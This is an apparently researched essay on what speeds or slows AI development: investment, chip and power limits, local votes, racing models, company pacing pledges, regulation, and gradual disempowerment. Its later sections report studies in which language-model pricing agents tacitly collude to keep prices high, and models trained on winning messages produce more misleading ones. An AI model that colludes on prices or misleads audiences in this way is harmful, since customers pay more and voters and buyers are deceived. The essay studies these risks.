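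So far, the wider economy offers little evidence to justify those expectations. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying boom in share prices. Much of the spending goes on imported equipment, so it adds less to American output than its size suggests. He describes the signs of productivity gains as "debatable and not large". Rapidly growing sales show that customers find AI worth buying, but Furman's figures give little support to the idea that AI is already enriching the whole economy enough to pay for its own expansion.

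### How the financial loop can reverse

The same feedback can work downwards. Suppose a company will make a profit of $20 billion next year and investors want a return of 10%. If they expect profits to grow by 7% a year for ever, the company is worth 20 ÷ (0.10 − 0.07), or about $667 billion. If they come to expect 5% instead, its value falls by 40% to $400 billion, even though it has lost no customers. Selling 3% of its shares would now raise $12 billion instead of $20 billion, so it buys fewer chips, its next model improves less, and investors may lower their expectations again.

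Debt makes the fall steeper. If a company borrows $8 billion towards a $10 billion data centre, and the building and its chips lose a quarter of their value, they are worth less than the loan. Lenders then become cautious with other companies too. Timcke, who draws on Marx's theory of crises, argues that AI companies have relied on credit and new shareholders to cover their losses, and that their investments will lose value if revenue does not catch up. He sees AI investment more as a response by investors who lack profitable alternatives than as a source of renewed growth.

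A crash would slow AI development but not undo all its progress. When telecommunications companies went bankrupt in the early 2000s, their optical fibre stayed in the ground and later businesses used it cheaply. The buyers of a bankrupt AI company's chips could likewise keep using them, although chips become obsolete much sooner than fibre. Researchers would also still know what they had learned. The main loss would be new computing power, which determines whether progress accelerates or slows in the worked example with β at 0.5.

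### Shortages of memory and electricity

AI companies have bought so many memory chips that other buyers are going without. The market researcher IDC says supply agreements and firm AI orders now take about half of the available capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, and shipments of both phones and computers to fall about 14%. It also expects about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

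So far, much of the burden of the shortage has fallen on other buyers. High prices are negative feedback, but they deter people who want a cheap phone before they deter a company that expects to earn billions from its chips. If AI already takes half of all memory, though, displacing everyone else can at most double its use. After that, its use can grow only as fast as manufacturers add capacity. High prices encourage them to do so, as they encouraged Smith's cloth merchants, but a memory factory takes years to build. AI companies cannot escape the shortage by moving to another country, because a few manufacturers supply the whole world.

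Electricity is a more local limit. Timcke cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will account for more than a fifth of the growth in electricity demand in advanced economies by 2030. A company that cannot get a connection in one region can often build in another, since a model trained in Texas works just as well in London. Large technology companies have also committed tens of billions of dollars to power stations, transmission lines and long-term supply contracts, so a shortage can lead them to pay for more supply. Until that supply is ready, other customers may pay more for electricity.

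Even a strict limit on electricity would not stop computing from growing. If a company could use no more electricity than it does now, but every two years replaced its chips with ones that do twice as many calculations per kilowatt-hour, its computing power would double every two years. That would be a severe slowdown if its computing power had previously grown ninefold every two years. But electricity would hold back AI as a whole only if it were scarce in most of the places where companies could build.

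### Votes on data centres and public opinion

On 3 November 2026, American voters opposed data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Their votes are a local example of the reaction against markets that Polanyi described.

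Most of these votes probably move construction elsewhere, because a developer needs only one town to agree. Suppose a developer has ten possible sites, and each town independently has an 80% chance of refusing. All ten refuse only about 11% of the time. If each town's chance of refusing rises to 95%, all ten refuse about 60% of the time. Local opposition can therefore have little effect on total construction until willing towns become scarce, and then a large one. Towns also watch one another, which could make willing towns scarce sooner. Even before then, developers lose time and may have to settle for worse sites.

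Many voters were objecting to a building near their homes, which is different from wanting AI to develop more slowly, but most Americans want that too. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 as *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought development was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*.

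Public opinion slows AI development only if it changes laws, what customers buy or where people are willing to work, and does so in enough places. In Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, people in Europe and North America were more nervous about AI and people in Asia and Latin America more excited, so some countries might welcome investment that others turned away. But by Timcke's figures, the United States received $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, about 83% of the world total. A US federal limit would apply to most of that investment at once, and developers could not avoid it by moving to another county.

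## Whether competition forces AI developers to go faster than they want

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed a call to slow AI development. Two months later Anthropic and OpenAI released their strongest public models so far. The companies may be in the same trap as Schelling's hockey players, or they may prefer to race and wish only that their rivals would not. Economists have modelled when rivals go faster than any of them wants, and the companies' conduct gives some evidence of whether this is happening.

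### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability, *c*, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures its enmity towards rivals. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with skipping precautions.

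Suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* are both 1, and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If both choose the same *s*, each wins half the time. A team that then cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01, which adds 0.01 × *s* to its expected payoff. The cut also makes the wins it would have had anyway less safe, which subtracts 0.005. Cutting safety therefore raises a team's expected payoff whenever *s* is above 1/2. Both teams cut their safety to 1/2, and half of all races end in disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 1/4, but it would have been 1/2 if both had stayed completely safe.

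With five teams, each would win only a fifth of the time anyway, so each has less to lose by cutting safety and gains from doing so until *s* falls to 1/5. In general, *n* teams settle at *s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), or at complete safety if that is 1 or more. Doubling the weight of skill or halving the enmity would make the two-team race safe. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ set to 1, to show how the chance of disaster also depends on what teams know.

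| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information about capability makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to compensate. When every team knows the others' capability, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. At an enmity of 1, for example, a team with a lead of 0.3 can choose a safety level of up to 0.3.

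### Racing because others race

The teams in Armstrong's model cannot choose to stay out of the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that above a certain number of competitors, firms race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

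An invented example with two firms shows how competition can push developers to go faster than they want. Each firm loses 10 in a catastrophe, and winning is worth 2. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if only one firm races and 25% if both do. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The table gives one firm's expected payoff.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm holds back** | 0 | −2 |
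| **Firm races** | −0.4 | −1.75 |

Each firm does best by holding back if the other holds back, and by racing if the other races. Neither would gain by breaking an agreement that the other kept, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. But if winning is worth 3, a firm that races alone can expect 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4, which is better than holding back. Each firm then does better by racing whatever the other does, so trust is no longer enough to prevent a race. Whether AI companies need enforceable rules or only reassurance that their rivals will hold back therefore depends on how they weigh the prize against the danger.

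The Chicago model also has implications for government policy. In the model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but it can make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. If one firm can convincingly commit to more caution, its rivals should slow down too.

### Whether one company's restraint is enough

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about restraint by a single company. In his main scenario, three companies race from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same pace for all three, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. When only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but by less.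 Making all three spend a quarter of their computing power on safety, without limiting their speed, would still leave a risk of about 54%.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the rivalry so that the companies in his model would choose the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how much a common rule could achieve if real companies race too fast, but it is not evidence that they do.

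Firms might also restrain one another without a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. Both firms race if the danger is slight, but they can keep pace with safety research out of self-interest if it is great, and in between either outcome is possible. Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and keeping pace with safety research would allow 5%. If the danger is the same however far they get ahead of the research, keeping pace is worth more to them jointly when racing carries a risk of disaster above 5% a year. Each firm might still be tempted to build up a lead.

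That temptation is greater when a firm can hide its progress, because it can get further ahead before its rival responds. Information about rivals therefore makes the race safer here, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite. In their model, teams choose a safety level only once, so knowing a rival's strength can lead a team to take more risk but cannot help it enforce an agreement.

People also seem more willing to develop unsafely when they are behind in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development. Companies may behave differently because they have boards, lawyers and reputations to protect.

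### Unable, unwilling or waiting for a rule

A company that calls for a slowdown but keeps going may be unable to slow down without losing customers, staff and investors to rivals. It may be able to slow down but prefer to keep its lead. Or it may be willing to slow down if its rivals have to do the same.

A company that wants to slow down but can't because of competition can be expected to do so once it has a comfortable lead, while one that doesn't want to slow down will keep going. A company that is waiting for a rule before it slows down can be expected to support one that restricts it as much as its rivals, and to let outsiders check that it complies. Public statements alone are weak evidence, because a company in any of these positions has reason to say that competition leaves it no choice.

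The employees' statement of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, comes from people who experience the pressure first-hand. But the signatories ask for tools that could slow development, not for a slowdown, and they want different things. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic in a crisis. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes another signatory, Dean Ball, as saying that most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. If he is right, those signatories fear being forced to go too fast later more than they object to the present speed.

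Some signatories run the companies they describe, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement is therefore better evidence that leaders want a common rule than that they are powerless to slow down.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its new policy promises transparency and safety efforts that match its rivals', according to *What's Happening Now* (2026). This makes Anthropic's caution depend on that of its rivals, as one would expect if it thought competition kept it from stopping alone. But dropping the promise did not change how fast Anthropic was moving, so the episode does not show what it would have lost by pausing. A company that simply did not want to pause would have had the same reason to drop the promise.

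### Delays that companies chose

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI therefore had some freedom to hold back a model, but customers may not want a deceptive one, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

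Withholding a model from customers does not necessarily slow research, because the company can still use the model itself. When Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

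Anthropic's delay to its next model is therefore more informative. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow.

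Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days after training an advanced model before using it to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference between what a company will do alone and what it asks of everyone is a rough measure of competitive pressure, if the company would really accept the longer wait. Both delays suggest that a leading company has some room to slow down, though waiting weeks is much easier than waiting years.

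### What the chief executives propose

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) set out three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to doing regardless of what other companies did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei noted that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. If so, part of the pressure to go faster comes from laws that governments could change.

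In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and a power to block training when safety has not kept up. He still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he expects AI to bring great benefits. A company led by someone with these views does not want to stop, whatever its rivals do, so the dispute is only about how fast it should go.

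He also described a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to be responsible. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Competition would then encourage caution, though the evidence is his own account. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also has to stay near the front to have this influence, which encourages others to race.

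On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). They suggested using Pachocki's measure of how well a model predicts text. Within days Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure is easy to game and would push companies towards improving models in ways it doesn't detect. Companies that all want a limit may still fail to agree on one, since any measure will constrain some more than others.

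### Whether the calls are self-serving

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The rules Anthropic proposed in June would apply only to very large models from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026). Most newcomers would be exempt, which weakens the simplest version of the charge. But rules can also help a leader by slowing large rivals trying to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but argues that Anthropic is winning the race and should not set its pace.

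Companies' specific requests reveal more than their general support for regulation. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden some state laws on AI safety. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the bill's federal standard was too weak to justify overriding state laws, and Anthropic said it would revise the provision. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework gave far more detail on how it would override state law than on how to measure risk. A company that mainly wanted to bind its rivals would have reason to define the measurements carefully, because rivals could exploit vague ones.

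Sceptics also suspect a financial motive, since warnings of great danger can make a product seem powerful. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that Anthropic's earlier call for a pause, in June, came days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. However, shares in AI companies fell after the September appeals, according to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, so talk of slowing down is a risky way to attract investors.

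In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a harsher statement, which charged that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #86*, November 2026). Anthropic's conduct does contrast with its words, but the same would be true of a company waiting for a common rule. The charge that Anthropic is unwilling to slow down is stronger where it could do more alone. It leads the field and has recently been profitable, so a wait longer than 14 days would probably not ruin it.

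### Whether talk of a race creates one

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that the rhetoric of an AI race could undermine cooperation over responsible development. In the two-firm example, whether rhetoric has this effect depends on how much winning is worth. When winning is worth 2, a firm does better by racing only if it thinks its rival is more than about 62% likely to race. If talk of a race raises its estimate from 50% to 70%, it starts racing, and its rival then has good reason to do the same. When winning is worth 3, the firm races whatever it believes about its rival, so changing the rhetoric alone would have no effect.

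Beliefs of this kind are common in the industry. Martin describes a "collective fatalism" about invention, similar to the view in the Mechanize essay. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic has called its work a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. If several companies reason this way, each gives the others more reason to believe that powerful AI will be built anyway. Customers and investors also drive the rivalry by rewarding the company with the best model.

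### Rules that bind every company

A rule can remove competitive pressure if it applies to all companies, limits what they compete on and is hard to evade. No law now in force limits how fast companies may improve AI.

| Rules | Status on 5 December 2026 | What they do about speed |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary; six companies signed in September | Nothing directly |
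| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | California's is in force; the others take effect at the start of 2027 | Require disclosure or audits, but set no limit |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August | Allows restrictions on access to the European market |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposals in the US Congress | Would let the government block dangerous models; the SAFE AI Act could also limit the growth of capabilities |

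The accord commits Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. It is not legally enforceable, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Outside auditors could still help verify a later agreement on speed.

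State laws mainly make companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The European Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026). At Anthropic's mid-2026 revenue, 3% would be about $1.4 billion, which is small relative to the company's value. Losing the European market would cost far more. Much of the race takes place inside the companies, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts testing there beyond the Commission's reach.

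The three bills in Congress go further, but none has become law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to removing the pressure because it would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the whole race lasts in Gan's main scenario. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

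Governments can act faster when they choose. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. But an order that slowed only one company would help its rivals, as in the brickmaker example.

### The United States and China

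An American law would leave foreign rivals free to continue. Amodei therefore wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that American companies can use their lead to be more careful. If American companies were eight months ahead and waited 90 days before using each new model to build the next, three waits would use up the lead, assuming Chinese companies kept up their pace.

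The lead might shrink more slowly than that, because Chinese companies learn partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers this the main reason the gap has narrowed, though people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). A slowdown by the leader would therefore also slow its followers, to the extent that they depend on copying.

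Restricting China's chips may protect the lead, but it makes an agreement harder to reach. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In November he said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

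The two governments have taken a smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that shared dangers such as loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. Some Chinese officials may see such dangers. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*). If both governments came to fear catastrophe more than they valued winning, each would have reason to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do so. They would still need a way to check, which the hotline does not provide because each side chooses what to report.

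## What changes when AI systems replace the participants

The Staffordshire pottery firms of 1863 could make children work long hours, but they still needed fit workers and customers with wages to spend. AI that did most jobs better and more cheaply than people would remove that limit on competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could then gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if each AI system did what its owners asked.

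### Why economies and states serve people

One argument starts from the claim that competitive markets broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Most people can buy things because someone pays them for their work.

People keep these systems serving their interests partly through deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting. But Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' need for human labour and thought may matter more. A government that needs skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers has reason to provide schools and to avoid provoking a revolt. Even a dictator needs police who will obey. Cultures also depend on people, so beliefs that ruin those who hold them tend to die out.

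If AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Strikers have no leverage over an employer who can do without them, and a police force of machines contains nobody who might refuse an order. AI may also pursue existing harmful rewards more effectively. For example, a company that profits from compulsive scrolling could use it to find more gripping material. Problems in one system then spread to others, because companies that grow rich from automation can buy influence over laws and opinion. If economies, states and cultures all change in this way, people may become unable to command resources or influence what happens.

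States that live on oil provide some evidence of how governments behave when they depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states can ignore their citizens more easily because they don't depend on taxing them. Oil income doesn't always have this effect, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But Norway still taxes wages and needs its citizens to work, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs neither their taxes nor their work.

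People could lose influence while growing richer. Suppose their spending doubles while total spending, including what AI systems buy for their own operations, grows twentyfold. People's share falls from 100% to 10%. They can buy twice as much of anything whose price stays the same, but if the price of land rises in line with total spending, they can buy only a tenth as much land as before. Kulveit and colleagues fear that food and energy could become unaffordable in a similar way.

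### From automation to policy and back

The loop might work like this in a hypothetical country where national income is 100 and the government taxes all income at 30%. Firms automate most jobs, which doubles national income but cuts total wages by two-thirds.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits and other income from capital | 40 | 180 |
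| Tax revenue | 30 | 60 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |

The government has twice as much money but depends far less on workers. It gains little from educating them and loses little if they strike. AI companies can spend some of their profits on lobbying, advertising and media outlets.

Suppose companies ask the government to repeal a law that requires people to make certain decisions in hospitals and courts. Repeal would raise profits by more than it cut wages, so it would also raise tax revenue. Voters may object, but they have less money for a campaign, and refusing to work would give them little leverage. The government repeals the law, firms automate more jobs, and wages fall again, so the companies' next request meets even less resistance.

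The government could instead share its new revenue with everyone. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this shifts the burden from the economy to politics. Citizens would then live on payments from a government that no longer depends on them.

None of these steps requires an AI system to seek power. Companies want profits, officials want revenue, and patients may want a cheaper hospital. But the argument depends on competition putting those who keep people involved at a disadvantage. Badly run firms often survive for years, so that pressure could be weak unless AI gave rivals a very large advantage.

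### Ownership, taxes and obedient advisers

Tom Davidson, who also worked on estimates of the research feedback loop, argues that people do not need wages to keep their influence. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. People could have AI invest their money, and truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose control. Davidson accepts that a few people might end up with nearly all the power. But he guesses that, if developers have learned to make AI do what people intend, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

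The invented country shows why ownership helps but may not be enough. Suppose a tenth of the population owns nine-tenths of the capital and earns a tenth of the wages. Everyone else's income before tax then falls from 58 to 36, even though the economy has doubled. A transfer of 22 would make up the loss, and the government has 30 more in revenue than before, so the country can easily afford to protect its people. But its government might not keep doing so.

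Kulveit replies that Davidson's remedies all depend more heavily on the state, which has to enforce property rights and collect the taxes. A worker who loses her savings today can still earn a living, but someone with no useful work to offer could not. Owners may also fail to keep their share when the economy changes quickly, much as English landed families fell behind industrialists. In 2025 most Americans had no direct way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic.

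Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI would obey. If it served the state as an institution, elected officials might merely approve its proposals. If it obeyed the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. He points out that British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although the king has little say. But the example also counts against the idea that power would be lost quietly, since Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649 and James II fled in 1688.

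Davidson makes a strong case against the claim that automation would leave every human powerless. His case is less reassuring for people who own little, since he agrees that states would have less reason to serve them. Both arguments also depend on what people come to want. Davidson expects people with money to pay for culture that serves them, while Kulveit replies that culture largely shapes what they choose to pay for, which is close to Winner's idea of reverse adaptation.

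### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios contain only positive feedback. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, but people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and people who lose work or autonomy to them, with different results in the United States, Europe and China.

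He adds that a prediction can defeat itself. If enough people believe that AI is about to escape human control, they may restrict it first. He calls this a "social singularity", a sudden break in social behaviour caused by the expectation of advanced AI. The November votes against data centres are a small example of people resisting before they have lost much.

The charge is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight and stronger democratic procedures. They argue that negative feedback exists now but may fail as people become less useful. They expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because complying with each one means giving up some benefit, which tempts companies or countries to evade it. They also argue that AI could help a government predict and suppress unrest.

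Jedlička's objection applies more strongly to the years before that point. Workers whom employers still need can strike, and soldiers whom governments still need can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues say little about how people might use this leverage while they have it. Opponents will have many chances to organise if automation takes decades, but perhaps only one election if it takes three years.

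Conflict might not leave ordinary people with more influence. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power. He also allows that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that people would win.

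### Pricing programs that avoid price wars

Software already makes some decisions that managers used to make, so economists can study on a small scale what happens when it competes. Pricing is the best-studied case. Suppose two shops each earn 10 a week when both charge a high price and 6 when both charge a low one. A shop that undercuts the other earns 14 that week, but the rival then matches the low price for three weeks. The first shop gains 4 in the first week and loses 12 over the next three, so it earns more by keeping its price high. Prices can stay high this way without any agreement between the shops.

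Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested in 2020 whether pricing programs could learn by themselves to keep prices high. They simulated firms that used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries different actions and comes to favour those that earn the most over time. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They typically made 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made over competing firms. When one cut its price, the other did too, and both returned to high prices over several rounds. But learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which would be too long for most real firms.

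Language models do not need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each copy was told to maximise long-run profit and could see both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. In half of the 42 main runs, the instructions also warned against actions that would undermine profitability. In the other half, they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets of instructions, but the first set led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's.

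In 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the instructions that had produced the higher prices. For a product that cost 1 to make, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. The mark-up was about two-thirds higher than it would be at the competitive price.

GPT-4 wrote notes for its next round, and some contained warnings against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, the experimenters restarted earlier runs with one in place of the original notes. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, while notes that recommended undercutting lowered them by a similar amount. Text expressing fear of a price war therefore helped to keep prices up.

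Sellers who use AI to set prices could overcharge their customers without meaning to. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not. Several honest sellers could receive the same assurance and still charge too much. Their customers would not want the high prices, but the sellers would have little reason to complain.

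Competition may correct part of the problem. When the two firms used different instructions, the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more. Firms that copied the more profitable firm would adopt those instructions, which led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level.

Rules and new competitors can also reduce overcharging. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first set of instructions and 29% with the second. Warning the programs reduced the overcharging but did not end it. The prospect of paying damages for high prices brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a third seller that chose its prices at random lowered them further.

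The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues did not know which stations used it, so they identified likely adopters from sudden changes in how stations set prices. In the 2020 version of their study, profit margins rose by about 9% at stations that adopted the software, but only where they had local competitors. In places with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted it and did not rise if only one did. This suggests that the software weakened competition and did not merely help stations forecast demand. But the researchers could not see inside the programs, so they could not tell whether the programs had learned to avoid price cuts or been designed to.

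These studies show that software can harm customers in a way that no one asked for, without any desire for power. The situations they describe are still far from gradual disempowerment, because people owned the firms, chose the goal and could replace the program. Human managers can also learn to avoid price wars, so software may only do more reliably what a market with few sellers already rewards.

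### Language models that compete for an audience

Competition can also change how a model behaves if companies train it on the outputs that win. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this by having two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages. The table shows the results of a version that also trained the models on the audience's reasons. GPT-4o judged which messages misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

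| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

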